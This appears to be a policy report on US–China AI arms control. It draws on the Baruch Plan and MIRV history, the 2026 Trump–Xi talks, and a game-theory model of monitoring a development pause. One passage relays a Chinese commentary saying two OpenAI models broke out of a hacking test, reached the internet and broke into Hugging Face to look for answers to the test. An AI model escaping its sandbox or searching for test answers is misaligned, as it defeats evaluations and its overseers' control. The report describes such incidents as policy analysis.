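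Baruch's reason was that a country could build a bomb quickly by seizing an international plant. It might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from nothing might need several years. The plan would have made a breakout faster by spreading these plants around the world. Even so, Acheson and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding punishments. The United States had itself insisted on a veto when the United Nations was founded, because it would not let others send its forces to war. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that some delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic".

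The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later. He proposed to ban the making and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing ones, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946). Controls would come afterwards.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control of uranium | Ban the weapons and destroy existing ones |
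| When the United States gives up its bombs | After controls are working | Before controls exist |
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | National governments |
| Inspection | Continuous, with wide access | Periodic |
| Veto over punishment | No | Yes |

Each plan required the other side to take the greater risk first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan before it knew whether the Soviet Union would agree to inspection. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until others could not arm.

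### Why the Soviet Union refused

On 31 December 1946 the commission approved the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, though talks continued until November 1949.

Soviet leaders had several reasons to refuse. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the American monopoly. Without the veto, the Soviet Union would have depended on an organisation in which the United States could usually win a vote. Foreign inspectors would also have seen how badly the war had weakened the country.

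Stalin may have opposed the Baruch Plan simply because he wanted his own bomb. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway draws on Stalin's papers and notes that Stalin had started a crash programme to build one in August 1945. In November 1946, after American criticism that the Soviet position ignored international inspection, Stalin approved a proposal for it, but this doesn't show that he wanted an agreement. Four decades later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

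The episode best fits the view that a follower will reject terms that keep it behind. Even after surrendering its bombs, the United States would have kept the experience of making them. Its monopoly helped it win ten votes but no important concession from the Soviet Union. Private information may have made agreement harder. Baruch's team recorded that the secretary of state, James Byrnes, thought the Russians knew little about atomic energy, whereas Stalin knew that his programme was under way. Americans who expected a long monopoly had little reason to improve their offer, and Stalin had little reason to make concessions to end it early.

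Historians disagree about whether better diplomacy could have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", given the mistrust between the two countries and their conflicting interests around the world. Wu puts more weight on the choices of American officials, who designed a system that would work technically but gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. Wu also says negotiators could have explored a 1947 Soviet amendment that would have let the control body make some decisions by majority vote. Another suggestion, which nobody can test, is that the United States might have won concessions on inspection by accepting Soviet control over Eastern Europe.

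American sincerity is also in doubt. A historian Wu quotes argues that by January 1947 the United States had so few troops that Soviet acceptance of Baruch's plan would have left it "naked". Nobody tried Stimson's direct offer, so the failure of Baruch's plan doesn't show that it would have failed. But Stimson wrote his memorandum after Stalin had ordered the crash programme, so an early offer would probably have had to stop a project already under way.

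### Several warheads on one missile

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was close to matching the United States in long-range missiles, but American engineers had a new advantage in the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The Soviet Union had tested only a simpler cluster of three warheads, though some American officials feared the cluster could do much the same job.

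| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1968 | The United States first flight-tests MIRVs |
| November 1969 | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) open in Helsinki |
| April 1970 | Each side proposes a MIRV ban that the other rejects |
| June 1970 | The first American missiles with MIRVs enter service |
| May 1972 | The two countries sign the first SALT agreements, with no limit on MIRVs |
| August 1973 | The United States announces that the Soviet Union has tested MIRVs |
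| 1975 | Soviet missiles with MIRVs are in service |

Supporters of MIRVs in Washington said that extra warheads would get past Soviet missile defences. They were also a cheap way to counter the Soviet Union's growing number of missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to give up a technical advantage. Opponents, led in the Senate by Edward Brooke, replied that the Soviet Union would copy the weapon and could fit more warheads on its larger missiles. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a mutual halt to new strategic weapons.

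Opponents also feared that MIRVs would reward whoever struck first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. Destroying all 1,000 silos would take 2,000 warheads, so an attacker with one warhead per missile would need twice as many missiles as it has. If each missile carried ten warheads, the attacker could use 200 missiles and keep 800. Each side would then have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

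The two proposals of April 1970 show why a ban was so hard to negotiate. The Americans proposed banning testing and deployment, with on-site inspections. They had already been testing for 20 months, so a test ban would have let them keep what they had learned while stopping the Soviet Union from learning the same. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests. Its engineers could then have caught up while the Americans kept their new missiles out of service. Without inspectors, nobody could have verified the production ban.

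Timing also mattered because the best way to check a ban was to watch for flight tests, which no longer worked once a country had finished testing. Radar and ships could observe the tests, whereas satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile.

The agreements of May 1972 limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The freeze did not cover warheads, so both countries could keep adding them. In the foreword to Wu's history that August, Congressman Clement Zablocki hoped the end of the arms competition might be in sight. A year later the Soviet Union was testing MIRVs. By the end of the decade many American officials feared heavy Soviet missiles, some carrying up to ten warheads, could destroy most American silos.

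Henry Kissinger, who had managed the talks for President Nixon, said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully in 1969 and 1970 about "the implications of a MIRVed world". A second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, limited missiles with MIRVs, but by then both countries had hundreds of them, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

Of the two cases, MIRVs provide the stronger argument for negotiating while ahead. The United States kept its advantage for about five years, then faced Soviet MIRVs on larger missiles. It might well have been safer if neither country had built them. But the case also supports the view that countries accept serious limits only near parity, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit MIRVs only after both had them.

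Historians still argue over whether a MIRV ban was possible in 1970. Critics of the Nixon administration say it added the demand for inspectors knowing Moscow would refuse, and never seriously explored a compromise. Defenders reply that Soviet leaders showed little interest in any ban that would have left them without a tested MIRV. Without a serious American attempt at a compromise, the Soviet refusal of one offer is weak evidence that a ban was impossible.

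The United States was also ahead in missile defence, but those negotiations turned out differently. Soviet leaders feared what the Americans might build, and they accepted a treaty with equal limits for both sides, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. This gives some support to McGuire's argument that fear of a leader's technology can lead a follower to negotiate. But the treaty gave the leader no permanent advantage, which must have made it easier to accept. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI limits, credits the SALT agreements with helping to make later reductions possible.

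### What carries over to AI

The most direct parallel with AI is the follower's objection to being kept behind. A rule that stopped China from training better models while American companies kept the ones they had would resemble the American test ban of 1970.

Groves and the CIA based their mistaken forecasts on a shortage of uranium. Forecasts of a lasting American AI lead similarly rely on China's shortage of advanced memory chips. The comparison is imperfect because making advanced memory is harder than mining low-grade ore. Still, evidence that China is getting around the shortage deserves more attention than the CIA gave to the calcium. Gordin sees two other parallels with forecasts of very capable AI. Companies keep relevant information secret, and forecasters often don't specify what they are predicting.

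A bomb test can be detected from far away, unlike progress in AI. On 9 September 1949, 11 days after the Soviet test, the head of the CIA gave Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific (Burr 2019). The United States detected this radioactivity before it had completed its detection network, according to the National Security Archive. A company could train a model that automates AI research without releasing anything into the air that a foreign government could detect. Negotiators would have to find some other sign of a breach, and might not agree on what counted as one.

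The American government owned the bombs that Stimson proposed to lock up, but private companies hold the AI lead, so a president who offered to stop AI development would first need the power to stop several competing companies. The same restriction would also cost far more now, because AI is already in wide commercial use, while the economic value of atomic energy was still unclear in the 1940s.

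There is also a point beyond which more nuclear weapons add little. Zaidi and Dafoe define it as the point at which a country can survive an attack and retaliate, and they see no obvious equivalent for AI. A government that has enough missiles to deter an attack can accept a limit, even if its rival has more. With AI, each improvement may be worth having, so it is harder to say when a country has enough.

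*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that the success of arms control depends partly on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horror. Hiroshima had shown the horror of atomic weapons before Baruch presented his plan, and the plan still failed. AI has had no comparable disaster. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute.

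Some differences from 1946 favour agreement today. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than they had then and that their interests were less directly opposed. They also warned against drawing firm lessons from a single case, since one large shock could have changed its outcome.

The pace of AI also makes negotiation harder. The first SALT talks took 30 months, and the American lead in MIRVs lasted throughout. If AI talks took as long and China stayed seven months behind, Chinese companies would pass the level American companies had at the start before the talks were a quarter finished. The United States might still be ahead at the end, but with newer models, and a limit based on the abilities of the earlier ones would be out of date before anyone signed it.

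## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to keep talking about it, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep people in charge of major military decisions. Neither agreed to develop AI more slowly or to accept inspections.

### From Beijing to Washington

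Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed at that month's Beijing summit to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The White House was slower to announce it, though Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts that Trump and Bessent more or less confirmed it informally. Bessent also described a protocol on best practices in May, but no finished version has been reported, and by November he was speaking more loosely of exchanging best practices.

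Officials took four months to meet. The September talks were the first on AI since Trump had returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They took place in New York during trade consultations, so Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who lead the economic talks, had AI on the same agenda as tariffs and farm purchases. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the AI talks "candid, in-depth and constructive", and in diplomatic language "candid" usually means the two sides disagreed.

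At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* quotes the White House fact sheet, which adds that both countries will call the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers that term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Chinese state media still use "artificial intelligence".

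The two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

Before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing had given a good reason for an incident channel. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, she warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. With a channel, the country whose system malfunctioned could explain that it had lost control of it. The other country would still have to decide whether to believe this, since an attacker could give the same explanation.

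It isn't clear that the channel exists yet. When Bessent described it on 10 November, he did not say whether it was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

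### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent expected the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, to advance the dialogue. In his 10 November speech, he said the two sides would compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement "firmly in command". He also warned that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

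Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The rule took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, but the meeting went ahead and lasted an hour.

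The main result on AI emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, but he did not mention armed forces (Xinhua, via Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

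Bessent's own wording also varied, from "any" military decision at first to "major military actions" later. Under the narrower version, a commander could order an attack and leave a swarm of drones to choose the targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on the agreement, raises the question of whether a person could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

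Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. For now, the evidence for it is an American official's description of a conversation, which the Chinese account supports only in general terms.

The exchange due by November may have been the presidents' meeting itself, as The Korea Times read the fact sheet. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention a separate session of experts, and no results from one have been reported. A fourth meeting should follow at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to the Russian report *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (AiF, 2026). AsiaOne expects the two to settle import duties and the future of their tariff truce there.

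### The nuclear promise of 2024

Xi had already made a narrower promise of the same kind in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*). The promise required little of them, since neither government had shown any wish to give that decision to a machine, but it still came a year after they had agreed to talk about AI.

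| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold expert talks |
| May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views on risk |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Humans must control the use of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | Dialogue set up and incident channel agreed |
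| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | By the American account, humans must be involved in major military decisions |

The Chinese delegation to the Geneva talks included diplomats and officials from the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI models, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). The two sides were therefore somewhat less mismatched than McGuire and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggest in describing American technical experts facing Chinese diplomats. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results of the talks as modest.

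Official talks on AI then lapsed until the New York session, 28 months after Geneva. That gap is four times China's average lag in frontier AI. The Trump administration has moved faster than Biden's did, taking six months to get from the promise of a dialogue to an understanding that covers more than nuclear weapons, although the earlier understanding may have made the wording easier to agree on.

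### Why Washington would not go further

Trump still refused any limits that might end the American lead. In Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, and called it "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Back in Washington on 20 November, he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but added, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

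Bessent sees no contradiction between these positions. In the CNBC interview he said the promise on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, the two countries can agree on anything that does not affect their competition in AI.

David Sacks objected that nobody could check whether China was keeping a promise to slow down. The same is true of the promise on military decisions. A foreign government can't see whether a person or a computer approved a missile strike, because the evidence would be inside command systems that both armies keep secret. Yet Bessent presented the understanding as one of the main achievements of the trip.

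The administration will apparently accept a promise it can't verify if a breach would do the United States little harm. Sacks's objection therefore applies more narrowly, to development limits. The United States could lose its lead if such a limit were secretly broken, so Washington would need much better evidence of compliance. That is a reason to work on verification before agreeing to limits, but Sacks uses it as a reason not to pursue limits.

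### What Chinese officials say they want

Chinese officials have called for AI safeguards all year, but they rejected the most prominent American proposal for a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's essay of 12 September, Guo said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether AI should develop more slowly.

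Much of the objection was to Amodei's pairing of cooperation with chip restrictions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press how Beijing might see the problem: if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) includes her remarks and the Chinese commerce ministry's claim that Washington was seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Chinese suspicion that restraint is a trap rests partly on this pairing, since an equal slowdown alone would not increase the number of months by which China trails.

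Beijing's concern about AI seems to be more than diplomatic posturing. According to the same report, the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

The strongest warning came in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), an essay signed Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). The essay says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that in an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, such systems could develop unintended goals and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can deal with these risks alone.

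Qing Yuan also blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls and for forming small clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan says this behaviour has damaged trust between the great powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open models and joint risk assessment. The message to Washington is that cooperation on safety would be easier with fewer chip restrictions. But Xi discussed human control of AI with Trump three days after the essay appeared online, on the day a new restriction took effect, so chip controls have not prevented cooperation that requires no concessions from China.

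An earlier commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026), places the danger mainly in American laboratories. It describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a hacking test in July, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. It compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. The commentary treats the incident as proof that the United States leaves too much to the market. This fits the Center for American Progress's suspicion that Beijing worries more about a reckless American company than about a Chinese one.

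The July commentary recommends continuing to develop AI, without a pause, while governing it faster through monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and clear limits on what AI agents may do. It also opposes countries putting their own security above that of others. Chinese officials could accept many rules of this kind and still try to catch up.

Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. Bessent would probably accept that description.

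### Rules from everyone else

Other governments have to regulate a technology that they mostly buy or download from the United States and China. The European Union has gone furthest with its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and imposes duties on the companies that supply them. A law like this works best on companies that would risk losing European customers if they didn't comply.

Chinese open-weight models weaken that kind of control, because a regulator has many separate users to supervise and no supplier that can withdraw the model. That independence appeals to governments worried about depending on American companies. Zhou Li (周, 2026) notes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese survey of AI governance, that Europe is adopting Chinese open models, among others, to reduce its reliance on any single American supplier.

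Running a downloaded model still takes chips, and Zhou says Europe has to import 60 per cent of its AI chips from Nvidia. The American rule of 16 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Control over chip exports therefore lets Washington shape those countries' data-centre industries without a treaty. So far Washington has used this power to decide who gets chips. It could also require buyers to meet safety standards, though that would give them another reason to look for Chinese chips, which Bessent believes are "many years behind".

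China presents itself as the defender of countries in this position. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries hold 87 per cent of large AI models and receive 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. The essay describes the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai, as China's answer to calls from the global South. Qing Yuan calls the United Nations the most authoritative forum but admits that it has struggled to coordinate anything, and complains that talks on a single technical standard often take years.

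Without the United States, rules from the United Nations or the Shanghai organisation would not bind the companies with the strongest models. If American allies wrote rules without China, those rules would not cover the main suppliers of open-weight models. Third countries can still decide how schools, hospitals and police forces use AI, and a large market such as the European Union can demand tests before a company sells a model there. But they have much less influence over how quickly American and Chinese companies develop new models.

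### Did the American lead make a difference?

Bessent said the talks were happening because the United States was ahead. China agreed to them while it was behind, but it had also done so under Biden. The Geneva meeting in 2024 took place in the month that China's longest measured lag, 14 months, ended. In 2026 the lag was perhaps half as long, yet the United States got slightly more, including an incident channel and a wider promise about military decisions. If leverage grew with the lead, the better result should have come in 2024. The comparison is weak because AI was far less capable in 2024 and fewer officials were worried about it.

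The timing also shows that neither China's catching up nor the summer's accidents started the process. The presidents agreed in May to hold a dialogue, two months before Kimi K3 appeared and before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Those later events may have made the September talks more urgent.

McGuire predicted that China would reject limits for as long as it thought it could catch up. China has accepted none, but there is no sign that Washington offered any, so the prediction remains untested. The two countries' agreements in 2026 are evidence against the stronger claim that China will not deal at all until the United States relaxes its chip controls.

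The best evidence that a follower waits for parity comes from nuclear arms control. On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States declared in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reporting the declaration, Global Times added that China's arsenal was far smaller than the other two, so three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage. Chinese officials may well make the same argument about a cap on AI development, but it would be harder to make because China is much closer to parity in AI models than in warheads.

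Trump's position fits the record too, since he has protected the American lead and given up nothing that would reduce it. But every agreement of 2026 required so little that both countries could have accepted it whether the lead was two months or two years. The lead also changed too little during the year to show whether a larger one would have brought better terms. And because the same officials were bargaining over tariffs, farm goods and critical minerals, even a Chinese concession on AI might have been made in return for something else. To test its leverage, the United States would have to offer something China wants, such as chips, in return for a limit on AI development that China would otherwise refuse.

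## Which rules could outlast the lead

The fourth premise of the case for negotiating while ahead is that terms the United States and China agree on now will still hold once China catches up. Whether they do depends on what one country could gain by breaking them and how soon the other would notice.

### What a secret breach would gain

An incident channel, through which governments tell each other about AI accidents, should survive if the leader and the follower change places. Hiding an accident saves a government some embarrassment but doesn't improve its models, so neither side gains much by breaking its promise to report.

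A rule to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists could also outlast the lead, since neither government gains when such groups get them. The United States needs this rule more as the gap closes. IFP estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Once they can, American companies can't keep those abilities from hackers by restricting their own models. The rule would burden China more because so many of its models are open-weight, but that difference comes from how Chinese companies do business, so it could persist if China took the lead.

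Limits on training or capability are harder to sustain, because a secret breach could change who is ahead. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains that each side has to monitor the other more closely when cheating would bring larger and faster gains. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less under the cap. With AI, a small breach might grow if the secret project automated its own research.

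| Rule | Gain from a secret breach | Dependence on who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Less embarrassment | Very low |
| Keeping dangerous models from non-state groups | Lower security costs, more users for open models | Low |
| Common safety tests | Earlier releases | Moderate |
| Human control of major military decisions | Possibly faster attacks | Moderate |
| Limits on training or capability | Possibly the lead itself | High |

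### The price of trusting a pause

Gan uses a game to study how long a limit on development could last. In the game, both countries agree to stop improving their models while continuing safety research. Each then chooses whether to keep its word or advance in secret, which gives each country four possible results.

| Result for one country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It breaks out, and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
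| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

These numbers come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A pause by both is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that achieves it.

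Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.0. Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. It would want to, since racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 as well. If q is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth

3.2 − 2.2q

which falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when q is about 32 per cent. A one-in-three chance of timely discovery is enough to remove the temptation.

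"In time" means within the response window. If monitoring turns up a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, the chance of a finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). That chance reaches 32 per cent when m × w = 0.383, so

monitoring needed = 0.383 / w

Halving the window doubles the monitoring each country needs.

There is also a limit to what they will pay. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of m, which makes the most they will accept 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The required monitoring reaches that ceiling when the window is

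0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

With a shorter window, checking the agreement costs more than the agreement is worth.

### Why the window shrinks

If China broke the agreement, the United States would have as long to respond as China needed to reach the paused American frontier. In Gan's example, that is 12 months on the first day of the agreement. The time then shrinks even if both countries fully comply, because they keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The gap between the models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes it sooner.

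| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the pause stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, and cooperation holds through month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. Gan's game ends at month 31.8 because the pause would then expire before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement works even at the start. If governments take two months to restart after discovering a breakout, the pause stops being worthwhile at month 10.9.

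If both countries promise equal amounts of safety research, and can check that too, the pause becomes safer and therefore worth more. In Gan's illustration, this extends cooperation to month 25.5. The countries could also limit their chips. The window shrinks only because compute grows, so a pause that stopped this growth would keep the window at 12 months.

### What the example assumes

Gan assigns values to survival and control without evidence, and also assumes the risks, the costs, the equal shares and a fixed 12-month window for an American breakout. Gan's follower equation produces the shrinking Chinese window, but it starts from the AI Futures Project's judgements about China's lag and catch-up time. Month 18.9 is therefore an illustration. The mechanism behind it is more reliable, because it requires only that compute grows and that monitoring costs something.

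Some of the assumptions favour the agreement. A 32 per cent chance of discovery removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent on the first day, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either would pay for.

The result also depends on how dangerous the race is. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the full model, where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Fear of disaster makes governments want a deal, but it can also make the deal harder to enforce. Early in the pause, a race would be so dangerous that a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused, so its threat to restart isn't believable.

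The game also treats being overtaken as a serious loss in itself. Suppose China broke out of the 36-month pause on its first day and the United States did nothing until the pause ended. China would pass the paused American models, but by Gan's calculation the United States would still be first, in month 39.6, to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout would matter only if China could use its temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or to gain leverage in a crisis. People who care only about who builds such AI first have less reason to worry about a Chinese breakout than the game implies.

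### Less time between equals

If the leader pauses, a follower that relies less on copying catches up sooner, which leaves less time to respond. In the table, China starts six months behind in every case, but how much it relies on copying varies.

| The follower | Response window at the start | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| Copies for 81 per cent of its progress | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
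| Copies for 61 per cent | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| Copies for 41 per cent | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| Copies nothing, has half the leader's compute | 6.0 months | Never starts |
| Copies nothing, has equal compute | 4.4 months | Never starts |

A fair estimate of China's catch-up time today is eight to 12 months, so cooperation could end anywhere from about month four to month 18.9.

If the two countries' models are equally good, any secret advance immediately puts the country that cheats ahead. An agreement can then work only if a small lead doesn't matter. Cooperation would last until month 12.4 if a country needed a 12-month lead to do real damage, but it could not start if six months were enough.

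Countries near parity are more likely to find the same limit fair, but they need more monitoring to trust each other. This is a problem for people who expect serious limits only near parity. A follower with as much compute as the leader requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring as the follower in Gan's main example. At half the assumed monitoring cost, even a leader and follower with equal compute could begin an agreement. Better verification therefore matters most for limits meant to outlast the American lead.

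In the game, a leader that uses its position to get better terms also makes those terms less likely to last. If the United States could expect 60 per cent of the control instead of half, cooperation would end in month 2.9, because China would gain less from the agreement and more from cheating. If the United States expected only 45 per cent, cooperation would last until month 25.7.

### What inspectors would learn

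Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman consider that expense negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. They think most arms control fails because inspectors learn more than whether the other side is complying. An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. If they are right, Gan's example overstates the importance of budgets and omits the larger security risk of being inspected.

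Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspectors. These ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies could count them. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making military aircraft. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have found that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low.

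Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The sites it guarded most closely included the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this interpretation contributed to the 2003 war.

The United States showed the same reluctance when it was ahead. A 1951 CIA report on disarmament proposals advised limiting inspections to protect American secrets, although it described inspections as the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

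In AI, American companies have more valuable technical secrets than Chinese companies, which already publish much of what they do. An inspector who learned how an American company trains its models could help China copy faster. In the simplified version of Gan's follower equation, doubling the rate of copying cuts China's catch-up time from 12 months to about eight, so careless inspections could shorten the response window they were meant to protect by about a third.

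China has other things to hide, such as how many smuggled chips it uses and what its armed forces do with them. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a state that conceals more about its economy and military, and less risky where civilian firms own the sites and a free press reports on them. By that standard, inspections in general would be riskier for China, even if they put American AI at greater risk than Chinese AI.

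### A treaty that gives up the lead

Published proposals for limiting AI differ in what they would do with the American lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the strictest. The institute wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until someone knows how to make it safe. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

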